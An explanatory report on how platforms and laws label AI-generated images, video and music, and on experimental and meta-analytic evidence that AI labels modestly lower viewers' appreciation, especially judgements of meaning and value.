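# Labelling AI-generated content on platforms and its effect on audiences' trust and enjoyment

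## What is an AI label, who applies it, and why?

An AI label is a notice to viewers that someone used artificial intelligence to make or alter a picture, video, song or text. The largest social media platforms began adding these labels in 2024. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, started that May after a recommendation from its Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews the company's moderation decisions, according to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*. That year YouTube also began labelling videos whose creators disclose AI use. The European Union, China and California have since passed laws that require some of this labelling.

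A label on a news photograph helps viewers judge whether the event happened, while one on a painted landscape only tells them how the picture was made, since nobody takes the landscape for a report. Researchers study whether knowing how a work was made leads people to enjoy it less, believe it less, think worse of its maker, or stop sharing and buying it.

### One picture, from file to screen

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT in September 2026 for a hyperrealistic image of a person walking down the street, as part of *Drowning in AI Slop*, their audit of labelling on four platforms. The image looked like an ordinary photograph and had no visible mark, but its file contained provenance signals, which are machine-readable information about its origin.

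One of these signals was metadata, which is text stored in the image file. It followed the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose records, called Content Credentials, can list the tool that made a file. Another was SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google that makes slight changes to the image's pixels, which a detector can pick up. Re-saving an image can remove the metadata, and a screenshot doesn't include it, while a watermark in the pixels is more likely to survive. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts again, most of the original signals were gone, apart from those that OpenAI's and Google's verification tools could still find.

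Creators get the first chance to disclose AI use, when they upload. YouTube's upload form, for instance, has an "AI use" field with the options Yes and No, and choosing Yes adds a label. The auditors kept the default settings and posted from an empty account, so any label on their picture had to come from the platform.

The platform's software then examines the file. Meta says it reads industry-standard signals and puts the words "AI info" on the post if they indicate that AI created the image. If they indicate that a person edited the image with AI, the information appears only in a menu. Twenty-four hours after the upload, Instagram and X had labelled the picture of the pedestrian. TikTok had not, although it lists C2PA metadata among the signals it uses for labelling.

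Many files arrive with no signal, so a platform can use a classifier, a program trained to recognise AI work from the content alone. A classifier makes an estimate, and it can mistake a human's work for a machine's. Since May 2026, YouTube has labelled videos in which its own systems detect significant photorealistic AI use, as it announced in *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026). Creators who think the system got it wrong can usually reverse the label, but not when YouTube has more reliable evidence, because the video came from its own AI tools or contains C2PA metadata indicating that AI generated all of it.

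### Kinds of label

Creators label some AI content themselves, and platforms label other content after detecting AI use. TikTok's label reads "Creator labeled as AI-generated" in the first case and "Contains AI-generated media" in the second. On Instagram and TikTok, the two platforms where Rijsbosch and colleagues could tell these labels apart, creators had applied roughly 40% of them. Viewers who notice who applied the label could draw different conclusions about a creator's honesty, depending on whether the creator disclosed the AI use or the platform detected it. YouTube does not display this distinction clearly.

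Labels also differ in what they describe. A process-based label describes how someone made the work ("AI-generated"), while a harm-based label warns of a possible effect on the viewer ("misleading"). The notices on all four audited platforms are process-based. The two categories overlap only partly, because a person can make a deceptive photograph with ordinary editing software, and an AI cartoon of a unicorn deceives nobody. A process-based label would mark the unicorn but not the photograph, which is the opposite of what a platform would do if its only aim were to protect viewers from deception.

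Platforms also differ widely in how much AI use calls for a label. In *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read the published rules of 40 popular platforms and found explicit definitions of AI-generated content or related terms on only nine. TikTok's definition covers anything that machine learning generated or modified. Pixiv, a Japanese illustration site, reserves the term for work in which AI carried out all or most of the production. An illustration with a hand-drawn figure and an AI-generated background would count as AI-generated under TikTok's definition but probably not under Pixiv's. Viewers rarely see these definitions, so they must guess from a label of a word or two whether AI made the whole picture or edited a small part of it.

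Most labels apply to a single post, but Instagram also has one for whole accounts. The label first read "AI creator", but Instagram has since changed the wording to make clear that the profile features an AI-generated person rather than a human who uses AI tools, according to TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real*. The company acted after users complained that they had followed people who seemed real and later learned that those people did not exist.

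### What the platforms require

The table gives the rules of four large platforms as Rijsbosch and colleagues recorded them in August 2026, with details from Meta's help page and YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*.

| Platform | What creators must disclose | Automatic labels | Where the label appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio; no duty for still images | Yes, from Meta's AI tools and industry-standard signals | On the post for most AI-created work; for some work, including AI-edited images, only in the menu or description |
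| TikTok | AI-generated or heavily edited content with realistic-looking scenes or people; a clear caption, watermark or sticker also suffices | Yes, from TikTok's AI effects and C2PA metadata | On the post |
| X | No explicit duty | Yes; X does not name its method | On the post |
| YouTube | Photorealistic content that AI generated or meaningfully altered; AI-made music that is the main focus of a video | Yes, from YouTube's AI tools, C2PA metadata and an internal detection system | Below the player, or over the picture in short videos; in the expanded description for unrealistic or animated work |

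Almost every platform uses realism to decide what creators must label, which exempts much of what most people would call AI art. YouTube's examples of exempt material include someone riding a unicorn through a fantastical world and an AI-generated missile in a fully animated video. Instagram also exempts creators from labelling still images, however lifelike. Either platform may still label a painting in the style of Monet if the file contains an AI signal, but its maker doesn't have to add a label.

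Platforms apply stricter rules to sound. Meta requires a label on songs with AI-generated vocals and on short videos with a realistic AI voiceover. YouTube requires creators to disclose AI-generated music but exempts those who clone their own voice for narration. In October 2026, YouTube extended its labels for AI-generated music to its streaming app, YouTube Music, as well as the main app (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube labels AI-generated music*).

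Practice is less consistent outside these four. Gao and colleagues collected their 40 rulebooks between April and June 2025, when 18 of the platforms had some provision for disclosing or labelling AI work. Fourteen set rules for creators and 13 described automatic labelling. The numbers have probably risen since then because of the new laws, but nobody has repeated the count.

Platforms ask creators to label AI content for different reasons. Six of the 14 platforms with rules for creators (Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Vimeo and YouTube) wanted disclosure when a viewer might mistake the content for reality. Three others, the art sites DeviantArt and Pixiv and the writing site Medium, wanted it when AI had done a significant part of the creative work, whether or not the result looked real. These three use the label to distinguish human work from machine work. DeviantArt excuses an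 image if the artist made its main subject and only a small component is AI-generated. Medium excuses little beyond help with grammar, outlines and fact-checking. The label "AI-generated" can therefore be meant to prevent deception on one site and to show who deserves credit on another, and people who use both can't tell which is meant from the label alone.

Platforms also differ in how they treat creators who do not disclose their use of AI. YouTube can remove videos by creators who consistently fail to disclose, or suspend them from its advertising revenue programme. It promises that a label will not by itself limit a video's audience or earnings. In August 2026 Instagram said it would demote AI-generated influencers who do not clearly label their accounts (Bell, 2026). Creators deciding whether to disclose have to weigh such penalties against the label's effect on audiences.

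### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act divides labelling duties between the provider, the company that offers a generative AI system, and the deployer, whoever uses it professionally. The provider must mark the system's output in a machine-readable format. The deployer must visibly disclose deepfakes no later than a person's first exposure to them, and cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark because viewers would need a special tool to read it. The deployer must also disclose AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed its substance or exercised editorial control over it.

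Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Content from before August does not need a label.

The Act's disclosure rules for deepfakes are less strict for art. It defines a "deepfake" as an image, sound or video that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission's official Q&A, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, extends "existing" to anything that could plausibly exist. ChatGPT's pedestrian would therefore very likely qualify if someone posted it among holiday photographs, but a watercolour dragon would not. If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic,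 creative, satirical or fictional work, the deployer must still disclose it, but only in a way that does not spoil the work for its audience or interfere with showing it.

The Act does not apply to private individuals. The European Commission gives the example of a person who makes deepfakes and spreads them on social media in a personal capacity, and who therefore has no duty to disclose them. If the person regularly earns money from it, the activity becomes professional and the duty applies. A hobbyist and a paid illustrator could therefore have different obligations when posting identical pictures.

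Because of this gap, platforms play a larger part than the AI Act alone would suggest. Another European law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services. Article 35 lists "prominent markings" on deceptive generated or manipulated media among the measures they may take. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that this is not a direct obligation, though the Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections recommend that platforms apply such labels and keep them in place when people re-share a post. The Digital Services Act also covers doctored photographs, whether or not anyone used AI to make them.

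China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Content* require labels on AI-generated content of every kind in any public online space, whether or not it looks realistic. Gao and colleagues describe China as the only country with nationwide rules this broad. California's AI Transparency Act, in the version the legislature passed in 2025, puts duties on the makers of large AI systems and then, from January 2027, on large platforms. The platforms must check the files they distribute for standard provenance data and let users see it.

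### What the public wants

Platforms and lawmakers both cite public demand for labels, and polls support this claim. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 US adults, 76% said it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or a person had made a picture, video or text, but 53% had little or no confidence that they could. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries for the music service Deezer. In the results, published in November 2025, 80% wanted clear labels on fully AI-generated music, and 97% failed a short listening test in which they had to distinguish AI tracks from human ones. Deezer has an interest in the result because it runs its own labelling system, but Pew, which has no such interest, also found that most people want to be able to recognise AI content and doubt that they can.

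This demand is somewhat broader than the rules above. The people in Pew's survey answered about pictures, videos and text in general, whereas the big platforms mainly require creators to label content that looks real. A user study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues (2026), which Rijsbosch and colleagues cite, also found that people would prefer labels on all AI-generated content on social media. But wanting information is a poor guide to how it will affect people. They can sincerely want to know how a song was made and then enjoy it less for knowing, an effect the pollsters didn't ask about.

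### What researchers measure

Studies of AI labels measure three different outcomes, and much of the imprecise discussion about whether people "accept" AI work comes from confusing them.

Appreciation is the viewer's judgement of the work, including how much they like it, how beautiful, moving, meaningful or creative they find it, and what they think it is worth. Researchers usually measure it with rating scales, for example from 1 to 7. Trust is belief that the content is accurate or authentic, or that its maker or the platform is reliable. A viewer might doubt a photograph because of its label but think better of the photographer for disclosing it. Engagement is recorded behaviour such as views, likes, comments, shares, bookmarks and purchases. It can differ from appreciation, since a person may scroll past a picture they admire or share one they despise. A disclosure penalty is a loss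 on any of these three measures that results from saying AI was used. Evidence of a penalty on one is weak evidence about the others.

In the standard experiment on labels, researchers randomly assign people to two groups and show both the same painting. One group reads that an AI system made it, while the other reads that a human artist did, or reads nothing. Random assignment should make the groups similar in taste, age and attitudes to technology, apart from sampling error. If their average ratings differ by more than that error allows, the label caused the difference.

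To compare studies with different scales, researchers convert the gap into an effect size, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread:

d = (average without AI label − average with AI label) / standard deviation

Suppose, as an invented example, that a painting averages 4.8 out of 7 without the label and 4.5 with it, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The effect size, d, is then 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2, which psychologists conventionally call small. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating with the label would be higher than about 42% of the ratings without it. Most of the variation in ratings would still come from differences between people.

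Several design choices affect how to interpret the measured effect of a label. The most important is the comparison group. If the alternative notice reads "made by a human artist", the gap between the groups may combine a penalty for AI with a bonus for the human, and only a third group with no notice can separate them. A study can also vary the true origin of the works, so that some people see a human painting under an AI label and others an AI painting under a human one. This shows how much of any dislike comes from the label and how much from the pictures, but it requires deceiving participants, some of whom may not believe the labels. Showing each person a series of works under a mixture of labels yields more data per person, but it draws attention to the labels, and participants may guess the study's purpose and answer to suit it.

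Data from real platforms avoid the artificial setting of an experiment but lack random assignment. Creators decide what to label, and those who disclose may differ from the rest in skill, subject or following, so a gap in likes between labelled and unlabelled posts could have causes other than the label. Users may also miss the label. An experimenter can make sure that everyone reads it, but the audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues found that only 60% of AI labels on Instagram were visible without opening the post's description.

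## Do people enjoy a picture less when they are told AI made it?

On average, people enjoy a picture less when they are told AI made it. The drop is usually small for ratings of liking and beauty, and larger for judgments of the picture's meaning, the skill behind it or its price. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with randomly assigned labels.

### The same paintings under two labels

Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments for *Humans versus AI* using 30 AI-generated paintings from the website Artbreeder. Half showed recognisable people or objects and half were abstract. For each participant, the survey software randomly labelled each painting "human-created" or "AI-created", so a typical person saw about 15 paintings under each label. Because the same painting was labelled human-created for some participants and AI-created for others, differences in quality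 between the paintings could not produce a gap between the labels.

Participants rated every painting from 1 to 5 on how much they liked it, how beautiful and how profound it was, and how much money it would be worth. They also reported which label they had seen, and the researchers discarded the roughly 2.5% of ratings where people got this wrong. The first study had 149 usable participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small paid tasks. The second had 148 from Prolific, a similar site for research, and added questions on the emotion each painting evoked, the story it suggested, its personal meaning, and the effort and time that had gone into it.

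| Rating | Advantage of the "human-created" label in Study 1 (effect size) | Advantage in Study 2 (points on the 1–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Beauty | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Profundity | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Worth | 0.61 | 0.52 |

Pictures labelled as human-made also scored higher on all five of the added questions. In Study 1, the label's effect on liking was so small that it only narrowly passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect on profundity was more than twice as large, and the effect on price was the largest. Price is the least direct measure of enjoyment, though, because someone can find a picture lovely and still expect it to sell for less if a machine could make many more like it.

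In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, Horton and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern using different pictures and questions. They showed 119 participants 28 images in a range of styles, 14 labelled as AI-made and 14 as human-made, and asked them to rate how bright, colourful, complex, emotional, skilful, inspiring, expensive and likable each one was. The AI label lowered all eight ratings, expensiveness and skill the most.

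These experiments had no unlabelled pictures, so part of each gap may arise because people rate a picture higher when told a human made it. Bellaiche and colleagues concede that "pro-human bias" would describe their finding as well as "anti-AI bias". *Detecting Metadata-Conditioned Response Drift in AI-Generated Visual Information Systems* (Jia, Zhang and Li, 2026) comes closer to separating the two. Its 92 participants rated four AI-generated images without labels and then again with labels. Ratings fell for the two images labelled as AI work and rose for the two labelled as human work, which suggests that both biases contribute to the gap in two-label experiments. The evidence is thin because everyone saw the same two images under the AI label, so something about those images could explain part of the change. Participants could also easily guess the purpose of the study, because they saw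 labels only the second time they rated the images.

Platforms mark AI work and usually put no notice on human work, so their users would see the label that lowers enjoyment but not the one that raises it. An experiment that compares the two labels therefore probably overstates how much an "AI info" label reduces enjoyment of a post.

### Pooling the experiments

Not every study has found a gap. Bellaiche and colleagues cite three papers from 2019 and 2020 in which people rated human and AI work about equally. The usual way to settle such a conflict is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments. De Rooij (2025), a researcher at Tilburg University, carried one out in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*. He searched for experiments published between January 2017 and September 2024 in which people viewed art and learned that AI had made it. These experiments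 compared it with art that had a human label or none, according to Dolan (2026) in *Bias against AI art is so deep*, a report for the psychology news site PsyPost that includes an interview with de Rooij. The measurements fall into three groups, based on a model of aesthetic experience called the Aesthetic Triad.

| Part of the experience | What it covers | Studies | Effect sizes | Pooled penalty |
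|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic perception | Colour, shape, layout | 6 | 16 | Small |
| Meaning | Profundity, creativity, skill, intent | 26 | 49 | Moderate |
| Emotion and value | Liking, beauty, awe | 27 | 94 | Small |

The counts of effect sizes in the table add up to 159, whereas Dolan gives a total of 191. De Rooij's preprint has the same three counts as the published paper, so the lower figure is not a misprint. Dolan's 191 is the number of effect sizes that de Rooij extracted from the studies, and both totals can be right if 32 of them were left out of the three pooled estimates, which are based on 159. The numbers of studies can't be added up in the same way, because an experiment that measured both beauty and profundity belongs in two rows.

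All three penalties are statistically significant. The larger penalty for meaning fits what Bellaiche and colleagues found for profundity, but this is not independent confirmation, because their paper came out within de Rooij's search period. De Rooij found that the effects varied between experiments by more than chance and the measured differences between studies could explain, and concluded that the bias is unlikely to be a fixed feature of how people respond to art.

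The most surprising result is the penalty for basic perception, in which people rate a picture's colours as less pleasing or less vivid after reading that AI made it. It also has the least evidence behind it. Rating scales don't measure eyesight, so these answers don't establish the change in perception that Dolan's headline presents. People who think less of a picture may mark it down on everything, including brightness. The eight ratings that Horton and colleagues collected did rise and fall almost together, with an internal consistency of 0.97 out of 1.

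### How often the label would tip a comparison

An effect size is easier to grasp as a chance. Pick one rating at random from people who read "human" and one from people who read "AI". If both sets of ratings follow bell curves of the same width, the chance that the "human" rating is the higher one is

P = Φ(d / √2)

Here d is the effect size and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The formula includes √2 because the difference between two randomly chosen ratings varies √2 times as much as a single rating.

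For a small effect, d = 0.2, the calculation is 0.2 / 1.414 = 0.14, and Φ(0.14) is about 0.56. For a moderate effect, d = 0.5, it is 0.5 / 1.414 = 0.35, and Φ(0.35) is about 0.64. A label with no effect would give 0.50. So in 100 such pairs the "human" rating would win about 56 times if the effect is small and 64 times if it is moderate, and the "AI" rating would win the rest. (Real ratings often tie, and the formula in effect splits the ties evenly.)

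*The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation* (Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel, 2025) found that people appreciated a picture less when it was attributed to AI. The study recruited people online and analysed answers from 470 people in the United States, in three separate groups. One group of 159 saw a picture attributed to a human artist, and another of 157 saw one attributed to AI. The remaining 154 saw no picture and served as a baseline for questions about attitudes to AI. Each viewer saw one of three images, a portrait, a river landscape or a castle in the clouds, all of which digital artists had made with the image generator Midjourney and posted on DeviantArt. Average appreciation, on a 7-point scale covering beauty and being moved, was 4.93 with the human attribution and 4.32 with the AI attribution. The effect size was 0.47, which means that a randomly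 chosen rating from the "human" group has a 63% chance of being higher than one from the "AI" group.

That gap is much larger than the one Bellaiche and colleagues found for liking, and the introductions may be part of the reason. The human group read that the artist was Mika J. Baker, born in 1956, who had studied at Dartmouth College, while the AI group read a short description of generative AI. The introductions therefore contrasted a person with a technology, a bigger difference than one word on a label. The scale also included items on meaning, and de Rooij found that the label affected judgements of meaning more than liking or beauty.

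The formula does not suit every published effect size. Horton and colleagues report 0.51 overall, but they divided the average gap between ratings of human-labelled and AI-labelled pictures by how much that gap varied from person to person. On that basis, roughly seven participants in ten gave the human-labelled pictures the higher average. The gap itself was only 0.18 of a point, so the label changed many people's ratings slightly. The figures in Study 1 of Bellaiche and colleagues come from each person's averages over about 15 paintings. Such averages vary less than single ratings, so putting those figures into the formula would overstate how often the label changes someone's judgement of one picture.

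### Where people look

Researchers have recorded eye movements to test whether people look at a picture differently depending on who they believe made it, because eye movements are harder than ratings to adjust to an experimenter's expectations. PsyPost's *Eye tracking study uncovers an implicit bias toward AI art* (2024) describes an early study of 34 undergraduates in the Tokyo area, none of whom had experience in art criticism. They viewed 20 landscape paintings by humans and 20 from the AI image generator Disco Diffusion, each for 20 seconds and without a label, and then guessed which were which. They looked equally long at both kinds, but longer at the paintings they believed a human had made. The students guessed only after looking, so they may have credited humans with the paintings that had held their attention.

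Wang, Leng and He (2026) used eye-tracking, ratings and creator labels in three studies of people without art training. Participants preferred paintings labelled as human-made when they could not reliably tell who had made them. Their gaze was more scattered when the label credited AI, but the eye-tracking results overall were mixed.

A scattered gaze is also hard to interpret. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* (2026), a review of this kind of research, warns against reading gaze as a direct sign of preference or quality, because people look longer at things that interest them, confuse them or seem to need checking. In one experiment it covers, viewers looked longer at AI-written subtitles than at professional ones and did worse on measures of comprehension. A viewer told that AI made a portrait might scan it for errors such as a sixth finger, or might lose interest and look around,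 and either would scatter the gaze. The eye-tracking evidence so far therefore does little to support the claim that a label alters basic perception.

### Age, attitudes and style

De Rooij found a much stronger penalty among older participants than younger ones, and suggests that a generational shift is under way, comparing the reaction to AI with nineteenth-century anxieties about photography. The age difference comes from comparing separate experiments, however, and those with young participants may differ in other ways. For example, university laboratories often recruit students, while online panels reach people of all ages, so part of the age effect could be an effect of the setting.

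An age difference has been hard to find within a single experiment. Bellaiche and colleagues saw no link, in either study, between a person's age and the gap between their ratings of pictures labelled AI-made and human-made, on any of the four main ratings. *Descriptive Statistics*, the online results of a much broader meta-analysis of how people respond to AI labels on products, services and advice, also shows no effect of age. The meta-analysis covers 440 effect sizes from 172 studies, only some of them in entertainment, with about 76,000 people. It offers some support for a change over time, since the average penalty was 0.42 in work published from 2015 to 2019 and 0.12 in work from 2020 to 2023. It is uncertain whether the penalty for art has also shrunk, because the experiments from 2026 still find one.

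Attitudes to AI predict the gap better than age does. In the second study by Bellaiche and colleagues, people who viewed AI favourably marked the AI-labelled paintings down less on all four main ratings. Among people Malecki and colleagues told that the artist was an AI, appreciation correlated with willingness to accept AI as an artist (0.49), while among those told the artist was human, the two were nearly unrelated (0.07). Viewers were asked about acceptance after seeing the picture, so enjoying it may have made them more accepting. Millet and colleagues (2023) found in *Defending humankind* that the gap also grows with the belief that creativity is unique to humans.

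Studies conflict on whether an AI label hurts some styles of picture more than others. According to Dolan, de Rooij found that representational art, which shows recognisable things, suffered a smaller penalty than abstract art on meaning but a larger one on emotion. In their first study, Bellaiche and colleagues found that the human label helped representational paintings more than abstract ones on both liking and profundity. The liking result agrees with de Rooij's result for emotion, but the profundity result conflicts with the one for meaning. Both of Bellaiche and colleagues' results were only just significant, and neither appeared in their second study. Malecki and colleagues also found no reliable difference between their portrait, landscape and castle. A platform could not use these findings to predict which kinds of picture a label will hurt most.

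De Rooij lists the source of the images as another influence on the size of the penalty. Bellaiche and colleagues used only AI pictures, so their "human-created" labels were all false. They also describe a 2022 experiment in which participants saw two abstract paintings by humans, one of them falsely labelled as AI-made, and tended to prefer whichever one had the human label. The penalty therefore does not depend on the label helping people notice a flaw in AI pictures.

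### AI as an independent artist

De Rooij's main reservation is that many of the experiments present AI as an artist working alone, whereas artists who use AI typically treat it as a material that they shape and select from. De Rooij thinks this framing brings to mind machines replacing artists, and may provoke a stronger reaction than a truthful description would. Both experiments described at length above present AI this way. Bellaiche and colleagues used the label "AI-created" and asked participants whether a human or "an artificial intelligence computer program" had made the image. Malecki and colleagues attributed their pictures to generative AI without mentioning the digital artists who had written the prompts.

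The broader meta-analysis tests this concern, although not for art specifically. The average penalty was 0.28 when the AI had extensive autonomy and 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero, when its autonomy was limited. The difference of 0.23 is very unlikely to be due to chance. About four fifths of the effect sizes came from studies of highly autonomous AI, so the overall average mostly describes the case that de Rooij considers unrealistic.

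If the same holds for pictures, these experiments are a fair guide to how people respond to an image that someone produced with a single prompt and posted unchanged. They would overstate the drop in enjoyment for the work of an illustrator who drew the figures and generated the background with AI. The effect of a short platform label will depend on how much of the work viewers assume the machine did.

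### Online panels and side-by-side choices

In de Rooij's pool, the penalty was larger in online experiments than in those run in laboratories or galleries. The broader meta-analysis also found a larger penalty online (0.26) than offline (0.16), but this difference could be chance. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Where does the bias begin?*, tested 65 people in a laboratory and still found that they liked paintings less under an AI label. The researchers also tried to avoid visible AI errors, a possible flaw of earlier experiments. They first asked more than 240 people to pick out the AI images from pairs of AI and human paintings, and kept only images that this group could not identify better than by guessing.

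The strong online results may not hold in galleries, where de Rooij is planning further research. Tilburg University's *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Art* describes a project that uses wearable eye-trackers in an exhibition. Social media users see labels on a screen, so an online experiment is closer to their situation than a gallery is. Online experiments differ from social media mainly in attention, since someone scrolling through a feed may barely look at the picture or its label.

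In the second experiment by Wang, Cao and colleagues, some participants had to remember a four-digit number while looking at each painting, which left them less able to think about it. The gap between the labels was much smaller for them than for people who could give the painting their full attention. In a third experiment, descriptions of about 30 words that suggested an interpretation also narrowed the gap. Glancing at a picture in a feed resembles viewing it while remembering a number, so the penalty for an AI label may be smaller there too, provided the viewer notices the label at all.

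Comparison increases the penalty for AI labels. In their first experiment, Wang, Cao and colleagues showed paintings in pairs, one labelled as human-made and the other as AI-made, which makes the contrast obvious. In the broader meta-analysis, the penalty was 0.38 when the same people judged both human and AI work and 0.19 when separate groups judged each. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated Art* (2025) likewise reports that people preferred human art when they chose between pictures, but not reliably when they rated each one separately. A feed that mixes labelled and unlabelled posts encourages some comparison but does not force a choice.

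### Favourites without a label

All of these experiments also depend on people believing what the researchers tell them. Viewers usually can't judge a picture's origin for themselves, which makes false labels easier to believe. In autumn 2024 the blog *Astral Codex Ten* posted 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and asked readers which ones a human had made. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers of the 11,123 people who took part. The median respondent got 60% right, when guessing would give 50%. Readers who volunteer for such a test are probably more interested in the subject than most people.

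The respondents also named a favourite picture. Chen and colleagues compared how people judged their own favourite with how everyone else judged the same picture, and with how the same people judged the other pictures. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to think a picture was made by a human if it was their favourite, and the link was about as strong for AI pictures as for human ones. These answers can't show whether the liking or the belief came first, because people named their favourite after judging all the pictures.

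People who were most negative about AI art chose an AI-made favourite 47% of the time, compared with 60% for the most positive group. In every group, between a third and two fifths of respondents had an AI-made favourite that they thought was human work. For them, an AI label would correct that belief. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people rated an image without knowing who or what had made it, then thought less of it after learning it was made by AI.

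## Why does the label change the experience, and is the change a bias?

When people think less of a picture after learning that AI made it, only their beliefs about it have changed. Chen and colleagues list three beliefs that recur in the research: that someone put effort into the work, that it has an authentic link to its maker, and that a mind with experiences of its own made it. Other explanations are that viewers want creativity to remain human or object to how companies train image models. These explanations overlap, since anyone who imagines an artist working on a canvas for a month probably imagines the effort, the intention and the authenticity together. Few experiments change one of these beliefs without changing the others.

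### Effort

People tend to rate a work higher when they think it took more time and labour, which psychologists call the effort heuristic. Todasco (2026), in *Know Your Author*, gave 254 people one of two stories of about 200 words, with a label crediting either a human or AI, or with no author line. Readers who saw the human label guessed that the story had taken 148 minutes to write, and those who saw the AI label guessed far less. Yet the labels did not systematically change the stories' average ratings.

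Readers who thought a story had taken longer to write enjoyed it more, even among those who saw the AI label. This fits the effort explanation but doesn't establish it, because Todasco randomised the labels and not readers' guesses about writing time. Someone who enjoys a story may assume that the writer worked hard on it.

Effort also seems to play a modest part in judgements of pictures. Kamper et al. (2025) asked people to judge artworks that adapted an existing image, varying how heavily the artist had altered the source, how much effort had gone into the source and who had made it. Dramatic alterations raised every rating. Effort affected only creativity ratings, and people sometimes found the low-effort versions more creative. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), people rated AI works moderately higher when they could see evidence of the process, but still preferred human makers. Thorough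 documentation made a work seem more authentic than signs of struggle or error did, so viewers may care more about knowing how a work was made than about how much effort it took.

### Intention and story

Viewers may also rate a picture lower because they think nobody meant anything by it. Bellaiche and colleagues' participants saw more of a story in paintings labelled as human-made, and this raised their sensory enjoyment, according to The Decoder's *People like human art more than AI art*.

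The experiments by Wang, Cao and colleagues fit this explanation well. People who had to remember a number saw each painting for only half a second and had 2.5 seconds to rate it. The others looked for at least five seconds and were told to consider the work's intended meaning. On a 7-point scale, the gap between the human and AI labels was 0.11 after a glance and 0.45 after reflection. Paintings with the human label scored nearly the same in both groups (5.39 and 5.24), but those with the AI label scored 5.27 after a glance and 4.79 after reflection. The instruction may have contributed to this result, because people were asked to look for an intention just after seeing a label that implied there wasn't one.

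In their next experiment, some participants read short descriptions suggesting what the paintings might mean. One described a lone figure in a snowy forest and muted greys that could convey stillness or longing. Each painting's description was the same under either label and did not mention a maker. The gap in liking between the labels was 0.40 without the descriptions and 0.12 with them. The descriptions made the paintings more interesting to people but not reliably more pleasant. According to the review *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks*, background information has a similar effect on human art, raising non-experts' understanding and interest more than their pleasure.

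Having something to think about may therefore matter more to viewers than proof that somebody intended it. Wang, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this is an interpretation, because they did not measure whether participants perceived an intention.

### Authenticity and the artist's part in the work

Researchers call a work authentic when it truly represents its maker's vision. Audiences judge this partly by whether the maker kept control of the process and whether the motive was personal or commercial. In *Co-creating art with generative artificial intelligence*, Messer (2024) tested how an artist's use of AI for only part of a work affects its authenticity.

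In the first of three experiments, 278 people saw the same landscape and read that an artist had painted it in oil on canvas. Some read that the idea was her own, and others that she had brainstormed with a chatbot. They also read that the layout came either from her imagination or from an AI tool that offered her several compositions.

| Source of the idea | Source of the layout | Authenticity (7-point scale) | Effort (7-point scale) | Novelty (7-point scale) | Liking (10-point scale) |
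|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artist | Artist | 5.53 | 5.18 | 3.05 | 7.90 |
| AI | Artist | 4.08 | 4.61 | 5.16 | 7.40 |
| Artist | AI | 3.52 | 3.68 | 4.97 | 6.35 |
| AI | AI | 2.87 | 3.49 | 5.12 | 7.01 |

The AI layout accounted for most of the drop in liking. When the idea was the artist's own, using AI for the layout lowered liking by 1.55 points, an effect size of about 0.72. Getting the idea from a chatbot made the painting seem less authentic but had no reliable overall effect on liking. The painting with AI behind both the idea and the layout seemed the least authentic, yet people liked it slightly more than the one where AI supplied only the layout. This fits the authenticity explanation badly, though the difference could be chance.

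Messer then used mediation analysis, a method for estimating how much of an effect passes through an intermediate belief:

effect through a belief = (change in the belief) × (change in the rating that goes with one point of the belief)

One of the ratings was recognition, meaning how much acclaim the painting deserved. When the idea was the artist's own, an AI layout lowered authenticity by 2.01 points and raised novelty by 1.92. Messer's estimates imply that each point of authenticity went with about 0.43 points of recognition, and each point of novelty with about 0.30. The drop in authenticity therefore went with a loss of about 0.86 points of recognition, and the rise in novelty with a gain of about 0.58. Viewers gave the artist some credit for novelty, but not enough to offset the lost authenticity. The method has the same weakness as Todasco's correlation, because people who dislike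 a painting may call it inauthentic for that reason.

The second experiment tested whether an artist can regain some authenticity by disclosing more. Its 116 participants read about a painter who generates landscapes with AI, picks one and paints it on canvas. One group read that he used an off-the-shelf generator, and another that he had trained the AI on a selection of his own pictures. A third group read about the training and his reason, which was to see nature through the eyes of the machine. Authenticity averaged 3.00 in the first group, 3.81 in the second and 4.32 in the third.

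Compared with the off-the-shelf group, participants who knew both facts thought the paintings deserved more recognition (4.06 against 3.10) and were more truly art (7.97 against 5.85 out of 10), but they did not like the paintings more. No participants read that the artist had worked without AI, so the experiment can't show how much of the penalty the disclosure removed.

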